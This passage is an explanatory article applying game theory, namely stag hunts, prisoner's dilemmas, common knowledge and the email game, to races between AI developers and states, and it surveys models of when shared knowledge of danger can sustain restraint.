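# Common Knowledge of Danger and the Harm Public Information Can Do in AI Races

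## What are common knowledge, public information and a stag hunt?

An AI race is a competition between companies or countries to build more capable AI systems before their rivals do. Safety work takes time and staff that a developer could use to get ahead, so a developer that fears its own technology may still press on for fear of losing. Whether rivals in that position can hold back together depends on the rewards and risks they face, what each knows about the danger, and what each knows about the other's knowledge. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have precise terms for these incentives and kinds of knowledge, and they developed most of them long before anyone applied them to AI.

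Suppose two developers each test their newest system and find signs that work at the present speed could end in serious harm. Neither publishes the results, so although both know about the danger, neither knows that the other knows. Each would slow down if it could count on the other to do the same, but from outside, a frightened company that keeps working looks much like a confident one, so both keep going.

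### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, represents such a situation as a table. Each developer can either pace, which means holding capabilities back so that safety work keeps up, or race, which means advancing at full speed. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a developer overall. The payoffs below are illustrative. In each cell, the developer's payoff comes first and the rival's second.

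If the danger is low, the payoffs are:

| Low danger | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer paces | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| Developer races | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

If its rival paces, a developer gets 6 by racing and 4 by pacing. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is better by 2 either way, so both developers race and get 2 each, though both would prefer the 4 they would each get if both paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) retells David Hume's 1740 version, in which two farmers need each other's help because their corn ripens at different times. The farmer whose corn ripens later expects no help once her neighbour's harvest is in, so she does not help him, and both lose part of their crop.

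High danger changes the table:

| High danger | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer paces | 4, 4 | −1, 3 |
| Developer races | 3, −1 | 1, 1 |

Assuming that a serious accident at one developer hurts both, every outcome in which either races is now worth less. A lone racer gets 3, less than the 4 it would get if both paced. But if its rival races, a developer still does better by racing too, because pacing alone would leave it behind and still exposed to the risk. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can each catch a hare alone but can catch a stag only together, so that one who waits for the stag while the other chases hares gets nothing.

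A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. The low-danger game, a prisoner's dilemma, has only one, joint racing. The high-danger game, a stag hunt, has two, joint racing and joint pacing. A developer that switches alone from joint pacing to racing drops from 4 to 3, and one that switches alone from joint racing to pacing drops from 1 to −1. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to pace needs an outside penalty behind it, because each developer does better by breaking it whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, each developer wants to keep the promise as long as it expects the other to keep it too.

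Joint pacing is better for both developers, but a developer that has no idea what its rival will do may not want to risk pacing. If it gives each of the rival's actions a probability of one half, then in the high-danger game pacing is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × (−1) = 1.5 on average, and racing is worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2. Because racing has the higher average, joint racing is the risk-dominant equilibrium. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed risk dominance in 1988 as one way to predict which equilibrium people will settle on.

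Risk dominance predicts behavior only moderately well. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled eight laboratory experiments with 970 subjects, who played stag hunts with changing partners and could not talk beforehand. For each game, the researchers calculated the highest probability of the partner choosing hare at which stag is still the better choice. The higher that number, the more people hunted stag. Where it was above one half, so that stag was risk dominant, most subjects chose stag by the eighth round. Where it was between 0.1 and 0.5, the share choosing stag in the eighth round ranged from 0 to 90 percent, depending on the game and the experiment. For the two developers under high danger, the number is one third, well inside that range. Risk dominance therefore does not prove that they will race, but it does mean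 that pacing requires a fair amount of confidence that the other side will pace too.

### How sure a developer must be

A real developer does not know which of the two tables applies. What it can do is compare pacing with racing in each of the four possible situations. The entries here are the payoff from pacing minus the payoff from racing:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| High danger | +1 | −2 |
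| Low danger | −2 | −2 |

Pacing wins in only one cell, where danger is high and the rival also paces. Let q be the probability of that combination. Pacing gains 1 with probability q and loses 2 with probability 1 − q, so its expected gain is q − 2(1 − q) = 3q − 2, which is zero or more only if q is at least 2/3. A developer should therefore pace only if it believes there is at least a two-thirds chance that danger is high *and* the rival paces.

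The rule is demanding because it requires both that danger is high and that the rival paces. A developer that is 90 percent sure danger is high, and thinks its rival would pace in that case with a probability of 70 percent, puts the chance of both at 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and should race. Even certainty about the danger may not be enough. Suppose each developer's tests have shown it that danger is high, but each sees only an even chance that the other's tests gave the same result, and a developer without such results would race. Then neither can put the chance that its rival paces above one half, so both race and get 1 each, although both know danger is high and both could have had 4 by pacing.

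The rival makes the same calculation, and its answer depends on what it thinks the first developer believes. Thomas Schelling illustrated this problem in 1960 with a couple who lose each other in a department store. Where the husband should go depends on where he thinks his wife will look, which depends on where she thinks he will expect her to look, and so on without end.

### Mutual knowledge and common knowledge

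A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone in the group knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a class of students who have each heard that the instructor will be late. Each may think she is the only one who knows. Once one of them mentions it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, although no student has learned anything new about the instructor.

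Let E(A) stand for "everyone knows A", E²(A) for "everyone knows that everyone knows A", and so on. Mutual knowledge of A requires only E(A), while common knowledge requires Eᵏ(A) for every whole number k.

The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in his book *Convention* (1969). He wanted to explain how conventions hold, such as stopping at a red light and going at a green one. He also had to explain how people with finite minds could have infinitely many levels of knowledge. He argued that a single event can be the basis for every level if everyone observes it, anyone who observes it can tell that everyone does, and it gives them all reason to believe the fact. People who reason alike, and know that they do, can then work out as many levels as they need.

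Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, formalized common knowledge for two people. He proved that if they start from the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then their current probabilities must be equal. So if two ideally rational developers have different estimates of the danger, and both estimates are common knowledge, the developers must have started from different priors, because different private evidence alone could not explain the disagreement.

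Lewis later regretted the term "common knowledge" because "there is no assurance that it will be knowledge". His account concerns what people have reason to believe, and a whole group can have reason to believe something false. A false alarm that everyone hears together can therefore coordinate people just as well as an accurate one.

### The muddy children

The standard demonstration that these levels affect behaviour is a puzzle about children with mud on their faces. The puzzle is older than the theory. In *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle*, Van Ditmarsch (2026) found a version with three philosophers in a 1942 puzzle book, and a possible ancestor in an 1823 footnote about a French parlour game.

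Alice and Bob have been playing outside, and both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father keeps asking whether either of them can prove that their own forehead is muddy. They reason perfectly and always answer truthfully and at the same time. Halpern and Moses (1990) prove in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that both children will answer "no" every time.

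Now suppose the father first says, "At least one of you has mud on your head." Both children already knew that, since each can see the other's muddy face. They again answer "no" to the first question, but both answer "yes" to the second. Alice reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud, concluded from their father's remark that he was the muddy one, and said "yes" the first time. He said "no", so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way from Alice's answer.

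The father's remark changed what Alice knew about Bob. Before it, her own face might have been clean for all she knew, in which case Bob would have seen no mud and would not have known that anyone was muddy. So E held but E² did not. She could have learned nothing from Bob's first "no" then, because he would have said it whether she was clean or muddy. After the remark, his "no" is evidence that she is muddy. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) point out in *Common knowledge revisited* that two muddy children need only the second level, though the remark supplies every higher level as well. Some tasks need more levels, and in the economist Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game even a long exchange of confirmations can supply too few.

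Halpern and Moses note that it would not have helped if the father had told each child the same thing in secret. Van Ditmarsch describes a subtler failure, which he adapts from an earlier version of the puzzle. The father openly tells three children, Anne, Bill and Cath, that each will receive a private envelope with information about the mud, but he does not say when. All three envelopes arrive before he first asks those who know whether they are muddy to step forward. If Anne and Bill are the muddy ones, nobody ever steps forward. When Bill stays put at the first request, Anne cannot tell whether he saw mud on her or had not yet received his envelope. The children trust their father completely, and their information would have been enough if he had said it aloud. They fail only because they cannot be sure that the others already have it.

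### Public and private information

Private information is a signal that only one player sees. Public information is a signal that all players see and that they all know the others see. The father's spoken remark is public and the contents of the envelopes are private, even though all the envelopes contain the same news. This definition is stricter than the everyday meaning of "public". Anyone can read a safety report on a company's website, but the report is public information among developers only if they all read it and know that the others have.

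Public information can also be inconclusive. If both developers trust a report that puts the probability of high danger at 0.8, each should pace only if it thinks the probability that its rival would pace under high danger is at least 0.83. If the report puts the probability of high danger at 0.6, neither should pace, however much it trusts its rival, because q cannot exceed 0.6. If the report establishes high danger for certain, both developers know that they are in the stag hunt, where joint racing is still an equilibrium. Common knowledge of danger therefore removes the rule's doubt about the danger, but each developer can still doubt that its rival will pace.

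It would be natural to think that more information, public or private, can at worst be useless. For one person deciding alone there is a theorem to that effect. Suppose for a moment that the rival is sure to pace whatever happens, and that the probability of high danger is 3/4. Pacing brings the developer 4 in either case. Racing brings 3 under high danger and 6 under low, or 3.75 on average, so the developer paces and gets 4. Now give it a free and perfectly accurate test of the danger before it chooses. It will pace if danger is high, for 4, and race if danger is low, for 6, which averages 4.5. (The rival, left with 0 in the low-danger case, might see the test differently.)

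Someone who looks at the evidence before acting can choose the best act for each possible result, while someone who does not look must choose one act for all of them. The informed person could still choose that same act every time, so she cannot expect to do worse, and she expects to do better whenever the evidence might change her choice. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sketches the proof and traces close forerunners to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by Leonard Savage. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to evidence that is itself uncertain.

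The theorem assumes that the person gives up nothing to get the information, updates her probabilities correctly, and then chooses the option she judges best. Wheeler argues in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* that it can fail even for a lone decision-maker, if her uncertainty is a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Few people dispute the theorem in the ordinary case, though, and Savage thought it almost obvious, since a person can ignore what she has observed.

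That freedom is worth much less in a game. Wheeler quotes the economist Martin Osborne, who explains that a player whose rivals know she has more information may end up worse off, because they will expect her to use it and act accordingly. *'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and Zamir, 1997) gives examples in which information helps every player, helps only the player who receives it, helps only the player who does not, or harms both.

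## Is competition between AI developers a stag hunt?

Common knowledge of danger can produce restraint only if joint pacing is an equilibrium once everyone knows the danger. It is an equilibrium in the high-danger table because a lone racer gets 3, while joint pacers get 4 each. Those numbers are assumptions, though, and if a lone racer got 5 instead, two developers would still race even if they shared every test result.

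Developers' statements do not settle whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take the exchange to suggest that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. A player in a stag hunt would answer that way, but so might a player in a prisoner's dilemma, who also prefers everyone slowing down to everyone racing. The two would differ only in what they did after the others had paused, when the player in the prisoner's dilemma would keep racing.

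### Two readings of the race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms control arrangement for superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because a state that broke out of it could gain a decisive advantage. Hunter Ash, writing on social media, rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons. He argued that a state can build a bomb without using it, but building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act, so a state that holds back has nothing to retaliate with. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) contrasts AI with fishing. Overfishing visibly destroys the fish the cheater wants, over many seasons, whereas a lead in AI may grow with time, stay hidden and need to be won only once. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), which models the United States and China, also starts from a one-shot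 prisoner's dilemma, which ends in mutual sabotage.

Both of the last two allow that the dilemma could be escaped. Root finds that accumulating existential risk could create conditions for cooperation. *Why AGI is not like climate change* concedes that the prize is worth having only if the winner keeps control of what it builds. It concludes that the game stays a prisoner's dilemma until evidence on whether the winner would keep control is common knowledge among the people racing.

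Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the racers' own premises that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and put survival first. They argue that these premises give a rival reason to attack the leading project before it succeeds. A system that could defeat a superpower's army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and even a successful project would concentrate power dangerously at home. States would therefore prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also reject the claim that racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. They think advocates of racing overestimate the benefits of winning and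 overlook how racing by one side provokes the other to race.

The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* reduces the disagreement to whether the probability of doom exceeds a threshold. Suppose that nothing changes if neither side builds superintelligence. If one side wins a race and keeps control of its system, it gains W and the other side loses W. If the winner loses control, which happens with probability p, both sides lose D. A lone builder then expects (1 − p)W − pD. When p exceeds W/(W + D), this is negative, so building alone is worse than joint restraint and the game is a stag hunt. Ash had put the necessary chance of doom "well north of 50%", but the formula gives a threshold of 50 percent only if doom is as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent.

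According to the post, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of doom at 10 percent or more. That places them in a stag hunt only if they also consider doom at least nine times as bad as the prize is good. A reader replied that the prize may look much larger to a lab leader who believes superintelligence could save him from dying of old age.

Katja Grace, who writes the AI Impacts blog, doubts that the obstacle is as great as people suppose. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, points out that Musk, Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman of OpenAI all describe AI as a huge risk, and that they are rich, powerful and good at doing difficult things. If they decided together to pause, she asks, what would stop them from winning over the other necessary people, including China's leader, and working out how to police the deal? In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she distinguishes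 what people do from what their incentives reward. The fact that several cities are rushing to haul wooden horses through their gates is not evidence that the horses contain treasure.

Grace's second point removes a common argument for the prisoner's dilemma, that everyone is in fact racing, because joint racing is also an equilibrium of the stag hunt. Her first point is harder to assess without knowing the payoffs. A conversation among four people might be most of what they need to cooperate in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma, however good they were at reaching an agreement, each would have reason to break it afterwards.

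### RAND's two-country model

Despite its title, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a model that can produce either a prisoner’s dilemma or a stag hunt. The paper, from the American policy research organisation RAND, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thought on most or all economic and military tasks. In the model, two countries each choose once between a baseline speed, which corresponds to pacing, and an accelerated speed, which corresponds to racing and takes resources away from reducing risk.

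Exactly one country gets AGI first. It receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for misuse, loss of control or war.

Accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by (½ − x)(A − B). If this racing gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, joint pacing and joint racing are both equilibria. Setting A = 7, B = 1, x = 1/6 and c = 3 makes the racing gain 2 and reproduces the high-danger table. Lowering only c, to 1, gives a lone racer 5 and turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

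The payoffs also determine how much trust pacing requires. A country should pace if it thinks the probability that its rival will pace is at least the racing gain divided by c. With a gain of 2, this threshold is two thirds when c is 3, as before, 95 percent when c is 2.1, and 20 percent when c is 10. The threshold never reaches zero, so joint racing remains an equilibrium however great the danger. This is because a single racer is enough to impose the full loss c on both countries. A country that paces while its rival races gives up part of its chance at the prize and gains no safety.

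Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, earning smaller returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, and joint pacing yields higher returns than joint racing until it does, the countries can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever after any breach, provided they can detect breaches. This holds even where the one-shot game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

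Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will favour acceleration until there are coordination mechanisms "grounded in a common knowledge of the global risks". The model supports this only indirectly. It assumes that both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks from the start, so it cannot show what happens when they don't. They leave incomplete information and differing perceptions for later work. The model does show that a shared belief in a high c makes joint pacing possible, but not certain. For further assurance, they rely on verification, which would let each country see that the other was keeping its side of the agreement.

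### Four worlds and a 15 percent risk

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) asks whether it could be in the interest of each of two rival states to stop developing superintelligence. In the model, a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, and both states suffer a loss of C if the winner loses control. One state may be ahead of the other, but the higher the technological uncertainty, σ, the less a lead or a burst of speed determines who wins.

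The paper's model has four possible outcomes, called worlds. In Preemption, joint racing is the only equilibrium. In Trust, joint racing and joint pausing are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, both states pause without needing assurance. In Subversion, the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe, while the laggard races to overtake it.

The 15 percent figure does not select one of these worlds. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as permanent loss of human control. They then hold it fixed and vary C. For two evenly matched states, their formulas give these ranges:

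| Assumptions | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% risk, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |
| 5% risk instead of 15% | below 2.9 | 2.9 to 5.2 | above 5.2 |

Under the first row's assumptions, a state is in a stag hunt if it considers losing control twice as bad as a safe victory is good. If it considers losing control ten times as bad, it pauses whatever its rival does. Roussel and colleagues judge that competition still dominates, but that C as governments perceive it has been rising since 2023.

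A capability gap shrinks the Trust range. With the first row's numbers, the range disappears once the leader would win about 79 percent of the time if both states made the same choice. Beyond that point, as C rises, the leader becomes willing to pause alone before the laggard becomes willing to pause at all, and the states pass from Preemption through Subversion to Safe Harmony. Assurance about the other side's intentions therefore matters mainly between states that are nearly equal in capability.

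Safe Harmony depends on the questionable assumption that a state that has "paused" can still win. In the first row, such a state beats an equally capable racing rival about 18 percent of the time, and wins safely when it does. That chance is why a state can benefit from pausing alone. A real moratorium would presumably leave a state with no chance of winning, and racing would then be the best reply to a racer at any C, as in the RAND model.

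### Firms that watch and respond

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that, like real developers, can change speed at any time and respond to what they see. At every moment, each firm picks a speed from 0 (a full pause) to 1 (a race), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and of institutions' readiness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can strike at any time, at a rate that stays the same or rises as the firm gets further above the threshold.

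Until then, a firm with capability A₁ facing a rival with capability A₂ earns profit at the rate exp(αA₁ − βA₂), where α is larger than β. A firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's, and equal progress by both raises both firms' profits. In this model, pacing means moving along the safety threshold at speed g.

Fudenberg and Koh look mainly for Markov perfect equilibria. These are strategies that depend only on the present position of the two firms and the threshold, and from which neither firm would gain by departing in any position. The result depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant disaster rate that would make a race starting from the threshold worth what it is actually worth to the firms. There are two cutoffs:

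- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), always racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and always racing is not.

The lower cutoff compares both firms racing with both firms pacing. Racing adds 1 − g to each firm's capability per unit of time, and when both advance, profits grow by α − β for each unit of capability. If the disaster rate is below that extra growth, the firms earn more when both race than when both pace. This is worse for restraint than a prisoner's dilemma, because the firms would not want even a perfectly enforceable agreement to pace. The public might still want one, because Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as the firms' loss from disaster.

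The upper cutoff depends on whether a leading firm does better by racing or slowing down when its rival never slows. If the leader holds at the threshold for a while, it loses part of its lead but gains a period without risk, because the rival is still behind. Once the hazard is high enough, the safe period is worth more than the lost lead, so "always race" can no longer be an equilibrium strategy.

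One of their examples sets α = 2, β = 1, g = ½ and the discount rate, which measures impatience, at 3. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. For firms that are level at the threshold, joint pacing is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit and joint racing 0.345. A firm that is slightly ahead gets 0.345 if it races at once. If it instead slows until its rival catches up, finds the rival still racing, and then races too, it gets 0.340, so misplaced trust lowers its payoff by about 1.5 percent. A lone pacer in the one-shot table does far worse because it cannot notice its mistake and speed up again.

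In the middle range, firms keep pacing because any departure would set off a race that never ends. Fudenberg and Koh prove when this works for a wide class of profit functions, provided the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff. Firms that start level at the threshold can sustain permanent joint pacing exactly when each prefers it to joint racing at every later stage. Faster safety progress also makes pacing easier to sustain. With a constant hazard, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the two cutoffs in the example to 0.1 and 0.2.

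Restraint can also come too late. If capabilities are already far above the threshold, safety takes a long time to catch up, and existing systems remain dangerous until it does. Once capabilities exceed the threshold by a certain amount, even firms that follow the pacing strategy will race.

### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

The threat of a race deters a firm only if its rival can see the breach. Laboratories use their newest systems internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the new capability. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces gains a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival can react. The rival then races too, but the lead is permanent, and the cheating firm earns higher profits until a disaster occurs.

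Below the lower cutoff, pacing is not an equilibrium however short the lag, and above the upper cutoff, joint pacing is possible with any lag. In the middle range, if the hazard also stays below the upper cutoff however far capabilities run ahead, pacing is an equilibrium only up to a maximum lag. With α = 2, β = 1, g = ½, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, the formula gives a maximum of about 0.61 units of time if the hazard is 0.9 and about 0.09 if it is 0.6. With a longer lag, both firms would prefer joint pacing but cannot sustain it, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The same danger and profits can therefore produce either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, depending on how quickly each firm finds out what the other is doing.

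With any lag, joint racing also remains an equilibrium outcome, even at very high risk. If two firms are level and one slows while the other keeps racing, the frontier advances just as fast and the danger is no smaller. Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker test of equilibrium here, which does not require a rival's threat to keep racing to be credible. They suggest that firms could shorten the lag by admitting an embedded evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, to track their internal research.

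Faster news can sometimes make restraint harder. In *Racing to Ruin*, their earlier model, stopping is permanent and each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to ruin are both equilibria, and with high trust two rational firms almost never race forever. Quick detection makes it safer to stop first, because a rational rival soon follows, but it also means a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. In one numerical example, each firm gives its rival only about an 8 percent chance of being rational. Cutting the average delay below roughly 2.3 units of time removes the equilibrium in which both stop together, and restraint returns only when the delay falls below about 0.6. In some models of hidden capabilities, knowing how far a rival has got,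 rather than whether it has stopped, can do a different kind of harm.

### Where common knowledge can make the difference

In all these models, a developer's choice depends on both how likely it thinks disaster is and how bad it thinks disaster would be compared with what it could gain by racing. Two executives who both put the risk at 10 percent may be playing different games because they weigh those stakes differently, and a public report that settled the probability would not resolve that difference.

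If both developers think the expected harm is smaller than the gain from racing alone, common knowledge of that belief gives them nothing to coordinate on. Restraint would then need some other support, such as an outside penalty or a long future of visible, repeated choices. Competition can also lead developers to race even when they are accurately pessimistic about the outcome. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical market size firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that when the winner takes nearly everything, greater shared danger widens the conditions for racing.

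Common knowledge matters most once the expected harm exceeds the gain from racing. When the harm is only slightly greater, the RAND payoffs imply that a developer must be nearly certain its rival will pace before pacing is worthwhile, so common knowledge of danger alone will rarely be enough. As the feared harm grows, developers need less confidence in their rivals, and shared alarm is more likely to be enough. When the feared harm is greatest, the models differ on whether developers need assurance at all, depending on whether one developer's restraint makes the world any safer while its rival races. If it does not, developers still need confidence in their rivals, however much harm they fear.

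Both developers must also be in that range. Suppose it is common knowledge that one is convinced the danger is high and the other is convinced it is low. The unworried developer races whatever the other does, and the worried one, knowing this, races too.

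## Why can restraint fail when every developer privately knows the danger?

In the two-developer example, a developer should pace only if it sees at least a two-thirds chance that danger is high and its rival will also pace. Its own tests can establish whether danger is high, but whether the rival paces depends on what the rival has found.

Suppose both developers initially assign a probability of 0.8 to high danger. If danger is high, each finds conclusive evidence of it with probability s, independently of the other. If danger is low, neither finds any. Both developers know all this, but neither sees the other's results.

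If danger is high, each developer has a probability s = 0.6 of finding the evidence. A developer that finds nothing lowers its probability of high danger from 0.8 to about 0.62, which is below two thirds, so it races regardless of what it expects its rival to do. A developer that finds the evidence is certain of the danger but sees only a 60 percent chance that its rival found it too. Even if it assumes that an informed rival would pace, pacing is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−1) = 2.0 and racing is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, so it races. When danger is high, there is a 36 percent chance that both developers find the evidence, and even then both race and get 1 each.

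When s = 0.9, a developer that finds nothing has even more reason to race, because the probability it assigns to high danger falls to about 0.29. A developer that finds the evidence now expects 3.5 from pacing and 2.8 from racing, again assuming that an informed rival would pace, so informed developers can pace. When danger is high, both find the evidence 81 percent of the time and get 4 each. In another 18 percent of cases only one finds it, and that developer paces alone and gets −1.

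An informed developer is equally certain of the danger in both cases, but at s = 0.9 it can fairly safely assume that its rival's tests also worked. This assumption becomes less safe as the number of developers grows. Suppose there are five, and one racing is enough to make the other four's restraint useless. An informed developer then needs all four rivals to have the evidence, and even at s = 0.9 the chance of that is 0.9⁴, or just under 66 percent. That is slightly too low to justify restraint, so all five race.

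### Messages that may not arrive

Restraint can still fail after the developers tell each other what they have found, if neither can be sure that its messages arrive. Computer scientists study the extreme case as the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray described in 1978. Two divisions of an army camp on separate hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, and either will lose if it attacks alone. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends word to attack at dawn, and the messenger gets through. But A doesn't know that, and B knows that A doesn't, so B sends the messenger back with a confirmation. Now B can't tell whether the confirmation arrived, and A would not attack without it.

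If neither general will attack without certainty that the other will too, no number of confirmations is enough. Halpern and Moses prove this by working backwards. Suppose some plan guaranteed a joint attack after a certain number of deliveries. Whoever sent the last message would attack without knowing whether it had arrived, so the plan would have to make the recipient attack even if it hadn't. That message would then be unnecessary. The same reasoning applies to the message before it, and eventually to all of them, which leaves two generals who attack without communicating at all. Halpern and Moses also prove that whenever two generals carry out a guaranteed joint attack, the attack is common knowledge between them. Messages that may get lost cannot create common knowledge that would not have existed without them.

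The developers need only a probability of two thirds, not certainty, but even a fairly reliable channel may not be enough for them. Halpern and Moses note that generals who would settle for a high probability of attacking together can easily find a plan. In Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game, published in 1989, however, the players fail to coordinate even though their channel is fairly reliable.

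In a version with the developers' payoffs, the first developer learns whether danger is high, which has a prior probability of 0.8. If it is, the first developer's computer automatically sends the second a message. The second developer's computer automatically confirms receipt, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 0.1 chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each developer sees only how many messages its own computer has sent, and then chooses whether to pace or race. The outcome follows step by step:

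1. If danger is low, the first developer races, because racing is better by 2 whatever its rival does.
2. If the second developer receives nothing, either danger is low (probability 0.2) or danger is high and the message got lost (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08). High danger then has a probability of only 0.08/0.28, or about 29 percent, so it races.
3. If the first developer has sent one message and had no reply, either its message got lost (0.1) or the message arrived and the reply got lost (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The chance that its message arrived is 0.09/0.19, or about 47 percent. If it did not arrive, the second developer races, by step 2. The first developer therefore cannot give its rival more than a 47 percent chance of pacing, and it races.
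4. If the second developer has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more, it faces the same odds. There is a 53 percent chance that the confirmation never arrived, which would put the first developer in the position described in step 3, where it races. So the second developer races too.

The same reasoning applies after every later message. Even after 20 messages, a developer still thinks its latest one probably got lost, and it has already worked out that a rival who missed that message would race. Both developers therefore race in every case, even when the first five messages all arrive and both know about the danger, know that the other knows, and so on for several levels. When danger is high, those five messages all arrive 59 percent of the time.

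A more reliable channel would not help, because if the channel loses each message with probability ε, the chance that an unanswered message arrived is (1 − ε)/(2 − ε), which is below one half however small ε is.

The confirmations cause the trouble. Without them, the first developer would be 90 percent confident that its message had arrived, and could pace. On receiving the message, the second developer would know that danger was high and that its rival was pacing, so it could pace too. When the computers send confirmations, a missing one lowers the first developer's confidence from 90 percent to 47 percent. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* changes the channel differently, by introducing a mediator who informs both players in the same way, so that neither depends on the other for the news. If the mediator's messages rarely fail, the players can coordinate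 even though the facts are at most mutual knowledge. Developers who find evidence independently at s = 0.9 are in much the same position.

*Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's result still holds when messages are timed more realistically, and that it extends to more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once. It may also hold when the players decide for themselves whether to communicate.

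Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, argues that coordinating can be rational in both stories, and that the models predict otherwise because they assume the players have common knowledge that they are rational. In the mail game, the case for racing after 20 messages has 20 steps, each of which assumes that the rival has followed the ones before it. A developer might reasonably doubt that. Suppose it sees a 47 percent chance that its latest message arrived, expects its rival to pace if it did, and sees a 37 percent chance that the rival will pace even if it didn't. The total probability that the rival paces is then 0.47 + 0.53 × 0.37, or about two thirds, which is just enough to justify pacing. The mail game is therefore better evidence about what perfect reasoners would do than about what two companies would do after a long and friendly exchange. Experimenters have since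 tested how people behave in such games.

### Common p-belief

At s = 0.9, two informed developers can pace without having common knowledge of the danger. In the mail game, they may reach many levels of knowledge and still race. The number of levels is therefore a poor measure of how close a group is to common knowledge. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, proposed a better measure, common p-belief. A fact is common p-belief if everyone assigns it at least probability p, everyone assigns at least probability p to everyone doing so, and so on without end.

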